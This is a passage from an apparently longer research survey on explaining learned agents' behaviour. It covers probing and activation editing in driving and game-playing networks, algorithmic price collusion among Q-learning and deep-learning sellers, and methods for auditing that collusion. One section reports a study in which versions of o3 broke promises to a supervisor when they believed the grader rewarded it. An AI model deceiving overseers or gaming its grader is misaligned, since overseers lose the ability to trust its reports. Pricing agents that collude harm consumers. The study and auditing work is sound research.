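The probes generally did better on the networks' activations than on the raw input, but the activations contained far more information about the car's own path than about other vehicles. The imitation network's probes had F1 scores that stayed below 0.1 for other vehicles and exceeded 0.5 for the car itself. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false identifications. With more training data, this network got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still didn't single out the nearby ones that were coming closer.

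The researchers then looked at the seconds before simulated collisions. Four, three and two seconds before the crash, the imitation network's activations showed little sign of a vehicle close to the car. A clear signal appeared only in the last second, too late to avoid the collision. The network trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to provide much data.

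This timing suggests that the cars crashed because they predicted the other vehicle's movement too late. But a hard situation could cause both the late prediction and the crash. Testing whether the prediction affects the plan requires changing the prediction and checking whether the plan changes too.

### Present, used and decisive

Suppose a seller's network receives data on how its competitor has treated other sellers. Some competitors retaliate against undercutting and others don't. If a probe can tell from the activations which kind the seller is facing, the activations contain that information. The policy uses the information if, in some situations, the seller would set a different price had the activations encoded the other kind. The competitor's type explains today's price only if it made a difference today. If demand is weak today, and the seller prices Low in weak demand against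 any competitor, the competitor's type doesn't explain the price, even though the policy uses it on other days.

An agent can predict its partner's moves fairly accurately without acting sensibly on those predictions. Raileanu and colleagues tested their method in a game where two agents collect colored coins. Each agent has its own color, which the other can't see. Coins of either agent's color raise their shared reward, and coins of the third color lower it. Two types of comparison agent learned to predict their partner's next move and were right about half the time, with five moves to choose from. Yet they collected as many coins of the harmful color as of their partner's color. They may have predicted moves from the positions of nearby coins without working out the partner's color, in which case they lacked the fact they needed.

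To test for use, researchers edit the activations and watch what changes. Jeon and colleagues took the activations g that represent another vehicle and added the direction w that the probe associates with a chosen future position:

g′ = g + α · w

where α sets the strength of the edit. (They averaged w over the four time horizons.) They then let the rest of the network run and used a second probe to read the car's own plan from a later layer.

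In 147 cases they edited the prediction to create a conflict with the car's path, and the plan adapted in 93 of them. In 34 cases they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, which improved the plan in 20. Across all cases, the edit worked in 36 of 59 for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learner and 40 of 64 for the third network. The imitation network often changed its route to avoid a conflict, but it planned to speed up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

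These results support the claim that errors about other vehicles cause errors in the car's plan, but the researchers only read the plan with a probe, and the car never drove the edited route. A vehicle's future position is also closely related to its present one, so the edit may have changed the network's estimate of where the vehicle was, as well as its prediction of where it would go. An edit can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal driving. In a few examples, the researchers inserted random predictions for comparison. Some left the plan unchanged, and one made it zigzag.

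In the language models that Sobotka and colleagues studied, pushing the activations towards a particular belief had only a small effect on the chosen action. The researchers calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs decoded by a probe would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Explaining one of these models' moves by its decoded belief would therefore often be wrong.

The order in which beliefs and decisions change is another clue. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) decodes unstated beliefs from language models reasoning about a repeated game and finds that these beliefs tend to change before the decision does. This is consistent with the belief driving the decision, but an earlier sentence in the reasoning could have changed both. The study therefore also deletes individual sentences and measures how the probabilities of the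 model's next words shift.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a test on a single decision can miss how one changed action affects the rest of a repeated game. The paper removes a direction from the model's activations and then replays the rest of the game, so that later decisions respond to the new history. If nothing changes, that doesn't prove the model wasn't using the information, because the network may also store it elsewhere. Poupart and colleagues warn more generally that methods of this kind can produce illusions of understanding.

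To test whether the information explains a particular action, we make the edit in the situation where the agent took that action and hold everything else fixed, including any random numbers the policy draws. If the action changes, it depended on the information.

### Giving a model a new belief

Editing activations requires knowing where a network stores a belief. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by teaching a language model something false and watching how its behavior changes, to find out whose preferences it follows. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its users or developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards.

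The researchers invent a world in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the parties want but never how AI models behave, so the model under study can't simply copy an example. The researchers train one copy of that model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks. The measure is

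gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the share of answers with feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the users. For most comparisons, the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of R, because a rate already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

The model's beliefs about what the grader wants and what users want have to conflict. If the documents described only the grader's preference and the model followed it, the model might be assuming that users want the same thing. This happened in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and it adopted the style. The researchers also avoid stating the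 preferences in the prompt, because the model might not believe them or might recognize that it is being tested.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

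The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the preferences are reversed |
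|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its tendency to side with the grader on coding style also grew during training, while how it weighed the other parties against each other changed little.

We can use these rates to calculate the minimum share of broken promises that depended on the beliefs. In the first condition, the late version broke its promise in 87 of every 100 runs, but with the beliefs reversed it would do so in only 9. At most 9 of the 87 broken promises would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 78, or 90%, depended on the beliefs. For the early version, up to 24 of the 40 could have happened anyway, so we can be sure of only 16, or 40%. The belief affects both versions on average, but it is a much safer explanation of a single broken promise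 by the late version.

This calculation assumes the measured rates are exact and applies to the retrained copies. The documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they made honesty more salient. A model that shows no gap may have failed to recall the documents during the task. The trend over training comes from a single run.

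### Responding well without a model

An agent can be perfectly suited to its partner without containing a model of that partner. The retaliator's rule uses only a record of whether anyone has undercut, with no prediction of what the competitor will do next.

The untested seller's table of values is a less obvious case. The training partner's prices helped determine its entry for High, but nobody can recover the partner's policy from that one number. If we lowered the entry far enough, the seller would switch to Low, which would show that it acts on its estimate of High's value. But the table contains no separate prediction of the competitor's price that we could edit.

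An agent that always trains with the same partner can learn a policy that suits that partner without representing what the partner is like, because that never varies. For the same reason, researchers can't train a probe for the partner's type on episodes with only that partner. If they test the agent with other partners, they may find information that its memory stored but its policy doesn't need.

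Good results with new partners don't settle whether an agent models its partners either. In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents that couldn't see their partners. Agents trained with a variety of partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new ones, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents model their partners. But varied training could also teach agents a routine that works even with bad partners, without any estimate of how good the current partner is. A probe and an edit would help decide between these explanations.

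If an agent has no model of its partner, we shouldn't explain its action by saying that it expected the partner to do something. Many learned pricing agents have no such model. The explanation for the untested seller should be that it prices High because High paid well when its training partner also priced High. Evidence for this kind of explanation comes from training. For example, we can train the seller again with a partner that undercuts and check whether the seller still settles on High.

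## Whether learned pricing agents keep prices high by threat of retaliation

A Q-learning seller doesn't separately predict its competitor's price, but it can still price high because of a threat of retaliation. If the competitor retaliated against undercutting during training, undercutting earned little, and the seller's table entry for it fell. Economists disagree about whether pricing agents learn to avoid undercutting in this way or stop trying lower prices, as the untested seller did.

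### Two sellers and 15 prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in a simulated market. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and the second one's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. Economists call this logit demand. A seller that raises its price loses some customers to the other seller and some who then buy nothing, but it never loses all of them. If the game lasts one period, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.473, and each seller earns 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925 and earns each of them 0.338. The sellers choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

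Each seller remembers both prices from the previous period and nothing earlier. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, and a table with 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Suppose a seller charges p in state s, earns a profit of π and arrives in state s′. It then updates one entry:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

The maximum is the highest entry in the new state. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts and is 0.15 in the main experiment. The competitor affects this update only through the profit and the next state. If undercutting leads to a state where the competitor charges a low price, the entries for that state fall, and the entry for undercutting falls as a result.

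At first the sellers choose prices at random. They do so less and less often, and training ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. In 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the sellers' final profits averaged 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so the collusion index computed from profits was 85%.

The high prices seemed to depend on future consequences. With a discount factor of 0.35, the index fell to 16%, and rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list could alone account for about 12%. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which can't retaliate, also earned only a little more than competitive profits.

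### The forced undercut

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took the trained sellers and forced one to charge, for one period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let both sellers follow their learned policies again. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it. They also tried all the other possible price cuts, and these almost always reduced its profit too.

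They concluded that the sellers had learned a reward-punishment scheme. On this reading, each seller prices high because the other would punish an undercut.

Calvano and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that the pair just drifts back to its usual prices after any disturbance. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. The researchers argued that this makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain as mechanical drift. The argument is not decisive, because a table of learned prices need not return smoothly. It can lead from any pair of prices to any other, so prices can fall further on the way back even if the fall deters nobody.

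### The same pattern without an equilibrium

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) constructed two policies that produce the same pattern even though one seller could safely undercut the other. Each seller can choose only High (the monopoly price) or Low (the competitive price). Each earns 0.3375 if both choose High and 0.2229 if both choose Low. If only one chooses Low, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180.

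The first seller prices High unless it was the only one to price Low in the previous period, in which case it prices Low again. The second seller prices High unless the first one undercut it in the previous period, in which case it prices Low. If we force the first seller to undercut, both price Low in the next period and then go back to High. The first seller gains 0.0304 at once and loses 0.1146 one period later, so it is worse off at any discount factor above about 0.27.

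But the first seller never retaliates. The second could price Low forever while the first stayed at High, and would earn 9% more in every period, so the high price is not an equilibrium. In this example, forcing the second seller to undercut would reveal this. With 15 prices, a profitable departure may take several periods and a particular sequence of prices, so a few forced undercuts can easily miss it.

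With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of policies. In about 57% of 1,000 training runs, the sellers did not reach an equilibrium with a reward-punishment scheme, but by the end both were pricing High about 75% of the time, so some of the high prices must have had another cause.

In 41% of the runs, however, both sellers learned a policy called win-stay, lose-shift. A seller with this policy prices High if both sellers chose the same price in the previous period, and Low otherwise. After an undercut, both sellers price Low for one period, which is enough to make undercutting unprofitable with these payoffs. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds that Q-learning sellers in a simplified market learn to punish price cuts, and that the most successful ones play win-stay, lose-shift. Q-learning can therefore produce real retaliation, at least in small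 games.

### Testing 1,024 frozen pairs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso return to the market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration. The average collusion index, computed from prices instead of profits, was 0.668. As before, they forced one seller to undercut the other. The other seller's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old prices or price cycle.

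They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This sends customers to the other seller, which therefore has nothing to punish. Yet in 960 pairs the other seller cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and the pair then returned to its usual prices, as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punish departures from them.

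This control shows that the response is not specific to undercutting. The response may still deter undercutting, because a seller that answers every price change with a price war makes undercutting expensive too. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behavior is possible in equilibrium, but it differs from the standard account of how human cartels work.

In another test, each trained seller faced a seller programmed to play grim trigger. Both started at a cooperative price, because a grim trigger that starts at a low price punishes immediately and then acts like a seller who always charges the competitive price. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 (77%) undercut the grim trigger within four periods and never returned to cooperation. They had evidently not learned to recognize a competitor that punishes.

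A trained seller could hardly have recognized a grim trigger, because it sees only the last two prices, and a grim trigger looks like any other seller at that price until someone undercuts it. The trained seller may also have rarely met the starting price with its own partner, in which case its table may call for a low price there. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the original partner's responses kept the seller from undercutting.

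As a further control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether the table is too simple to hold a punishment policy. They wrote two such policies by hand into tables of the same size, one that forgives an undercutter and one that never does (a grim trigger), and both worked as intended. This shows that the table can represent punishment, but not that Q-learning can easily find it. Calvano and colleagues never saw a grim trigger emerge. They explain that sellers experiment constantly during training, so two sellers using grim triggers would soon start a price war and stay in it for a long time.

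They also compared each seller's reactions to its competitor's prices with the replies that would earn the most in a single period. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.18. But a punishment often reduces the punisher's own profit at first, so we wouldn't expect it to match the most profitable short-term reply.

### Why the return to high prices proves little

With learning and exploration off, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. If we draw these steps as arrows in a strategy graph and follow them from any state, we eventually reach a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89%), every state leads to the same fixed prices or the same cycle. These sellers return to their usual prices after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut can't be evidence that they were responding to the undercut in particular.

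Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values to check whether small tables return to their earlier prices even without training. Training made the return more reliable and faster. The random pairs returned in 70% of trials and took 14 periods on average, compared with 99% and 5 periods for the trained pairs.

Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing. In 92% of their runs, the sellers returned to their long-run prices from every state, which they took to mean that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Both readings fit the graph. Two sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift also return to High from all four states of the two-price game, and neither can gain by undercutting. Sellers that always return to the same prices may therefore still be deterring each other from undercutting. To test for deterrence, we have to add up what a seller earns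 while prices are returning to their long-run level and compare the total with what it would have earned otherwise.

### Rematching the sellers

If each seller has learned a general method for keeping prices high, that method should also work with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers from different runs and letting them keep learning without random exploration. The profit index dropped from 85% to about 20% and then rose again.

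In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired trained sellers with new rivals and turned learning off, so the results reflected only the policies the sellers already had. On average, the rematched sellers returned to competitive prices. The researchers describe this as overfitting to the rival each seller had trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their own sellers, also with learning off, using 2,000 random pairings and starting each from all 225 states. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

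This rules out the idea that each seller has a collusive policy that works with any similar competitor. The explanation therefore has to include the seller's original partner, as it does when Hanabi players fail with unfamiliar partners.

It doesn't rule out threats within the original pair, because a punishment scheme can be as specific to a pair as any other convention. Suppose one seller punishes every price except 1.78 and another punishes every price except 1.82. Each deters undercutting by a partner that shares its price, but the two would start a price war if paired with each other. Even if they shared a price, they might return to it by different routes after a disturbance, and nearly all of the 225 starting states are disturbances.

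### Undercutting once and undercutting repeatedly

The most important test is whether undercutting is profitable. In 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%), a forced one-period undercut lost money. On average, it raised discounted profits by 0.035 in the first period and lowered them by 0.208 afterwards. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso thus confirm the earlier result.

They then looked for the most profitable departure from the learned policy. Freezing the partner's policy turns the game into an ordinary one-agent problem with 225 states, which can be solved exactly. The best policy earned on average 17.5% more than the learned one. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response, and both sellers did so in only one pair.

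In the earlier pricing game, where a lone undercutter earns 15 and the other seller earns 2, a single undercut can fail while a longer plan succeeds. Suppose the competitor prices Low if the seller undercut it in the previous period and High otherwise. The seller's policy is to always price High.

| What the seller does | Its earnings by period | Total at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Never undercuts | 10, 10, 10, 10, … | 200 |
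| Undercuts once, then follows its old policy | 15, 2, 10, 10, … | 197.4 |
| Prices Low in every period | 15, 6, 15, 6, … | 212.3 |

The competitor does retaliate, enough to make a single undercut unprofitable. But the seller loses more than it needs to, because under its old policy it returns to High just when the competitor prices Low. By staying at Low, it can limit the loss and then undercut again in the next period.

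Calvano and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict the 17.5% figure. In about half of their runs, both sellers played a best response in the states they visited, and on average the sellers gave up only 0.2% of their profits by not playing one. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the 0.2% measures only what a seller could gain by changing its price once and then following its old policy. The description of the method supports them, because it mentions solving a system of linear equations. That is enough to value a one-time change, but the equations for the best long-term plan are not linear. The figure averaged 1.8% over all 225 states. On this reading, a plan that gained 1.8% at every step would be worth about 36% in total, because at a discount factor of 0.95 a steady gain is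 worth 20 times its one-step value. A gain of 17.5% is therefore quite possible.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also used a different training procedure, stopping after a fixed number of periods and regularly restarting the game from random prices. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best policy still gained 10.4% on average, and a single undercut lost money in all five.

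Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the departures that would be profitable. This describes the finished policies correctly, but retaliation may still have helped produce them. A Q-learning seller experiments by occasionally choosing a random price. Late in training these experiments are rare, so most are single departures followed by a return to the current policy, and single departures are usually unprofitable. The other seller's responses may therefore have taught the seller to avoid undercutting, even though someone who knew the other seller's policy could exploit it. This is compatible with their conclusion, since they don't deny that retaliation has some stabilizing effect against simple departures.

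### How prices can stay high without threats

High prices can also arise between sellers that cannot threaten each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites a model by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza in which the sellers have no memory, so neither can react to the other's past actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling.

The two-price game illustrates how this can work. Suppose both sellers have been pricing Low for some time. Each seller's estimate of Low falls until it drops below its older estimate of High. If both switch at about the same time, each earns 10, which confirms that High is a good choice. If one then tries Low, it earns 15 at first, but the other earns only 2 and soon switches to Low too. Both then earn 6, their estimates of Low fall, and they may return to High together. The estimates rise and fall together because both sellers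 learn from the same combinations of prices.

The sellers in the 15-price market do have memory, so this model is only a possible explanation of their behavior. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add another explanation, which is that the sellers visit fewer states as random choices become rare, so the entries for the other states stop changing. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average. But many of those updates happened while the other seller was also still choosing at random, so many entries reflect that earlier behavior rather than how the other seller acts now.

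If this is right, giving the agents more prices to choose from should weaken collusion, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. With training time held constant, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller effect, with their index still at 70% for 100 prices. They measured profits, which change little near the monopoly price, and used a different stopping rule, so the figures are hard to compare.

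In 2023, the four economists who had published the original experiment defended their view that the collusion is genuine. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they cited the sellers' response when one was forced to undercut and the dependence of high prices on the discount factor. They contrasted genuine collusion with spurious high prices, which arise when the sellers' tables start with very high values.

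Comparing sellers with different discount factors provides a good argument against the idea that the sellers merely failed to learn, since a seller that ignores the future should be just as likely to overlook a profitable undercut. But changing the discount factor also changes how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, as Calvano and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of future punishment.

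### Deep learners

All of these sellers used tables. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. One neural network estimates how profitable each price is, and another chooses any price within the permitted range. Because one experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, the sellers learn in about 50,000 periods instead of about a million. If prices change every hour, that is still nearly six years. Over 100 runs, final profits averaged about 30% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

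Frick froze the sellers' policies and forced each seller in turn to undercut for one period. The undercut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. This percentage counts the two sellers in each simulation separately, although the paper's summary describes it as a share of simulations. The share of simulations in which neither seller could gain by undercutting is therefore at most 36%.

The percentage alone is also weak evidence of punishment. It was 41% early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At the competitive price, a seller gains nothing by undercutting, whether or not the other seller retaliates.

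The price paths are more informative. Where the undercut failed, the other seller cut its price sharply in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Frick also mapped where prices go from every starting point in one representative run. The sellers returned to high prices after a small disturbance, but settled near the competitive price after a larger one. The return to high prices was therefore not inevitable in this run, whereas it was in 89% of the pairs with tables. Each of the other runs had one or two points where prices settled.

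Where undercutting once did pay, the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a percent. Frick also found that, of the undercuts that failed when they lasted one period, 83% failed when the seller charged the same low price for five periods. Charging other prices for one period was on average no more profitable than the standard undercut. These tests are stricter than the original one, but they don't include plans that adapt to the other seller's response, and the 17.5% gain came from adapting in this way.

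| Study | Sellers | Departures tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Tables, 15 prices | Every one-period price cut | The standard undercut fails in over 95% of cases |
| Den Boer and colleagues | Tables, 2 prices | Every alternative policy | About 57% of runs reach no collusive equilibrium |
| *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* | Tables, 15 prices | One-period undercut | Fails in 92% of pairs |
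| *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* | Tables, 15 prices | Best possible policy against the frozen partner | Gains 17.5% on average |
| Frick | Neural networks, any price in a range | One-period undercut | Fails in 36% of tests |
| Frick | Neural networks, any price in a range | Same low price for five periods | Fails in 83% of the cases where the one-period undercut failed |

Whether sellers learn to retaliate also depends on the learning method. Frick mentions another deep learning method, proximal policy optimization, which reached more than 80% of the possible profit gain in about 5,000 periods. Sellers trained this way charged high prices whatever the other seller did. An auditor who saw only the prices would find them more suspicious than the sellers that had learned to retaliate.

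### Penalizing retaliation

If threats keep prices high, a regulator or developer could try to remove the threats. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, do this with a training method called CURB, which subtracts a penalty from the seller's profit:

adjusted profit = profit − λ · TV

TV is the total variation distance between the seller's price probabilities after the competitor charged an unusually low price and its price probabilities after the competitor did not. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each price, so it is 0 if the seller ignores the competitor and 1 if the seller never charges the same price in both cases. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. Among the three sellers described earlier, the retaliator scores 1 until someone undercuts. The demand-follower and the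 untested seller score 0, so the penalty gives them no reason to change.

CURB's second part suits the untested seller better. Every 100 periods, it adds five invented experiences in which the seller undercuts and nobody retaliates, which raises the seller's estimate of what undercutting is worth.

In the 15-price market, the penalty and the invented experiences together reduced the average profit index from 0.88 to 0.003 with λ at 0.2. The penalty alone lowered it only part of the way, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. If the sellers had merely overlooked the gains from undercutting, we would expect the invented experiences to lower the index more. If retaliation had been the only thing keeping prices high, the penalty alone should have been enough. The results are consistent with both causes contributing, but they are not a clean test because the penalty changes what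 the sellers are trying to maximize, and five invented experiences may be too few to outweigh 100 real ones.

Sivachandran and Paleja explicitly assume, based on the earlier experiment, that punishment sustains the high prices. They prove that with a large enough penalty, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can survive training. The proof doesn't rule out both sellers charging high prices regardless of what the other does, which is why they added the invented experiences. It also requires a penalty larger than the difference between a seller's highest and lowest possible profits, which is about 1 in the units of this experiment. Sivachandran and Paleja used penalties of at most 0.5 in their experiments, so the proof doesn't cover the low prices they observed.

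The penalty could also discourage ordinary competition, because a seller that lowers its price to keep its customers after a competitor's price cut is reacting to the competitor too. CURB does not penalize a seller that always charges the competitive price, but the problem could arise in a market where costs change.

A penalty on reacting to the competitor may also miss some collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. After undercutting, a seller responds to its own low price in a way that makes the undercut unprofitable, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. The penalty gives such a seller little reason to change.

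### Breaking up pairs

If high prices depend on a particular pair of sellers, a regulator could instead disrupt the pairing, for example by encouraging a new competitor to enter or by requiring one seller to retrain. The rematching results suggest that this would lower prices immediately if the policies are frozen. It should help whether the original pair relied on threats or on habit, because the new partner doesn't share the convention.

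The effect may not last if the sellers go on learning. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, rematched sellers returned to high prices within tens of thousands of periods, less than a tenth of the original training time, although the new prices were somewhat less profitable. Consumers would benefit in the meantime, and 20,000 periods is more than two years if sellers change their prices every hour but only two weeks if they change them every minute.

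The algorithm's design can also defeat this remedy. Eschenbaum and colleagues retrained their sellers so that each could see only its own last price. When they paired these sellers with new partners, prices stayed almost exactly as high as in training. This result suggests that forbidding pricing algorithms from observing competitors' prices, as a regulator worried about retaliation might want to do, could make it easier for collusion to carry over from one competitor to the next.

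## Auditing pricing algorithms with limited access

Researchers who train their own pricing agents can read every entry in the tables and calculate what each price would earn. Regulators rarely know this much. They may be able to test a frozen copy of each firm's policy, or they may see only the data that one firm's algorithm recorded, or only the prices posted in the market.

### Measuring the shape of a strategy graph

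Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider a regulator that can query each frozen policy for the price it would set in every possible state. The responses are enough to draw the strategy graph. The regulator doesn't need to know demand, costs, how the sellers learned, or even which price is which.

A simplified version of the simulated market from the earlier experiments has only three prices: Low (the competitive price), High (the monopoly price), and Medium (halfway between them). Each seller remembers both prices from the previous period, so there are nine states. If both sellers always price Low, all nine states lead straight to Low–Low. If the sellers instead collude on High and respond to any departure with one period at Low, High–High leads to itself, Low–Low leads to High–High, and the other seven states lead to Low–Low.

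Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure how the states lead to the attractor, the pair of prices or price cycle where the sellers end up.

- *Maximum betweenness* is the size of the largest bottleneck. For each state outside the attractor, we count the states whose route passes through it, including the state itself, and take the highest count. It is 1 for sellers that always price Low and 8 for the colluding sellers, whose routes all pass through Low–Low.
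- *Attractor in-degree* is the number of states that lead to the attractor in one step, including the attractor itself. Sellers that always price Low score 9, and the colluding sellers score 2.
- *Average path length* is the average number of steps to the attractor. It is 8/9, or 0.89, if both sellers always price Low, and (1 + 7 × 2)/9, or 1.67, if they collude.

All three rest on the idea that sellers can deter undercutting only if low prices follow it. Colluding sellers should therefore pass through a punishment state, while competing sellers can return directly to the competitive price.

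The three-price game has 101 known equilibria across all discount factors. Maximum betweenness is always 1 in the 28 that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify as competitive, and at least 5 in the 25 fully collusive ones, where both sellers settle on High. The mean in-degree is 6.75 in the competitive group and 2.48 in the fully collusive group, and every fully collusive equilibrium has a longer average path than any competitive one. In the remaining 48 equilibria, prices settle on Medium and the averages lie in between.

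Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices, using six discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the collusion index, which is computed from profits, correlated with maximum betweenness (+0.67), in-degree (−0.67) and path length (+0.57). A correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation in the index, so none of these measures can reliably classify a single pair.

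Pooling pairs with different discount factors could also exaggerate the relationship, because the discount factor may affect profits and the graph separately. Among pairs with a discount factor of 0.95, the correlation was still +0.73 for betweenness and −0.56 for in-degree, but only +0.24 for path length. With a different learning algorithm and five prices, the three correlations were +0.66, −0.41 and +0.55.

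### What a bottleneck can mean

A bottleneck punishes undercutting only if prices there are low enough to make undercutting unprofitable, but the measures don't depend on prices. Suppose two sellers normally price Medium, and after any departure from this they both charge High for one period before returning to Medium. An undercutter gains immediately, then earns the monopoly profit in the next period. This bottleneck rewards undercutting, yet the sellers get the same scores as a pair that punishes it.

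| Both sellers' policy | Where prices settle | Maximum betweenness | In-degree | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Low | Low | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Always High | High | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| After a departure, Low for one period, then High | High | 8 | 2 | 1.67 |
| After a departure, High for one period, then Medium | Medium | 8 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Grim trigger | High, until someone undercuts | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |

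The second row matters for the untested seller. If two such sellers have learned to price High in every state, their graph has the same shape as that of two sellers who always price Low. The regulator would have to look at the prices to tell the two pairs apart.

A bottleneck can also arise just from the way trained sellers' policies return to their usual prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found that most pairs return to the same prices from every state. If only one state outside this attractor leads directly into it, every route back must pass through that state, whether or not the detour lowers an undercutter's profit. Among Eschenbaum and Meylahn's most collusive pairs, the largest bottleneck typically lay on the routes from 223 of the 224 other states. That result is consistent with a punishment scheme, but also with policies that return to the usual prices through a single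 state without punishing undercutting.

A bottleneck can even remain after the collusion ends. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn rematched sellers from different training runs, the collusion index averaged only 0.14, yet the largest bottleneck still lay on the routes of 89 states on average. Among these pairs, betweenness had almost no correlation with the index (+0.06), but in-degree was still negatively correlated with it (−0.46). A bottleneck may therefore be left over from the sellers' training, so a regulator can't assume from it that the current pair is colluding.

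The measures also miss the retaliator. If two sellers both use grim triggers, no other state leads to High–High, so the graph splits into two unconnected parts. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the larger part, which contains the eight states that end at Low–Low, so the pair looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria they class as competitive, 27 have a collusive part that this method leaves out. When they instead measure the part of each graph with the highest final price, the correlation between betweenness and the index across the 101 equilibria drops from +0.94 to almost zero.

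This blind spot may not matter much for Q-learning sellers, which rarely learn grim triggers. In 97.7% of the 1,800 runs, the sellers' final prices were in the larger part of the graph. A regulator can also look at current prices to see which part the market is in. A high price that no other state leads back to would itself be a reason to investigate.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the measures as a first screen and give no cutoff for collusion. If the screen finds a bottleneck, the regulator can look up the prices there and, with an estimate of demand, calculate whether those prices make undercutting unprofitable. The number of questions the regulator has to ask can grow quickly with the sellers' memory. Two sellers that each choose among 15 prices have 225 states if they remember one period and 50,625 if they remember two.

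### Testing a seller's own records

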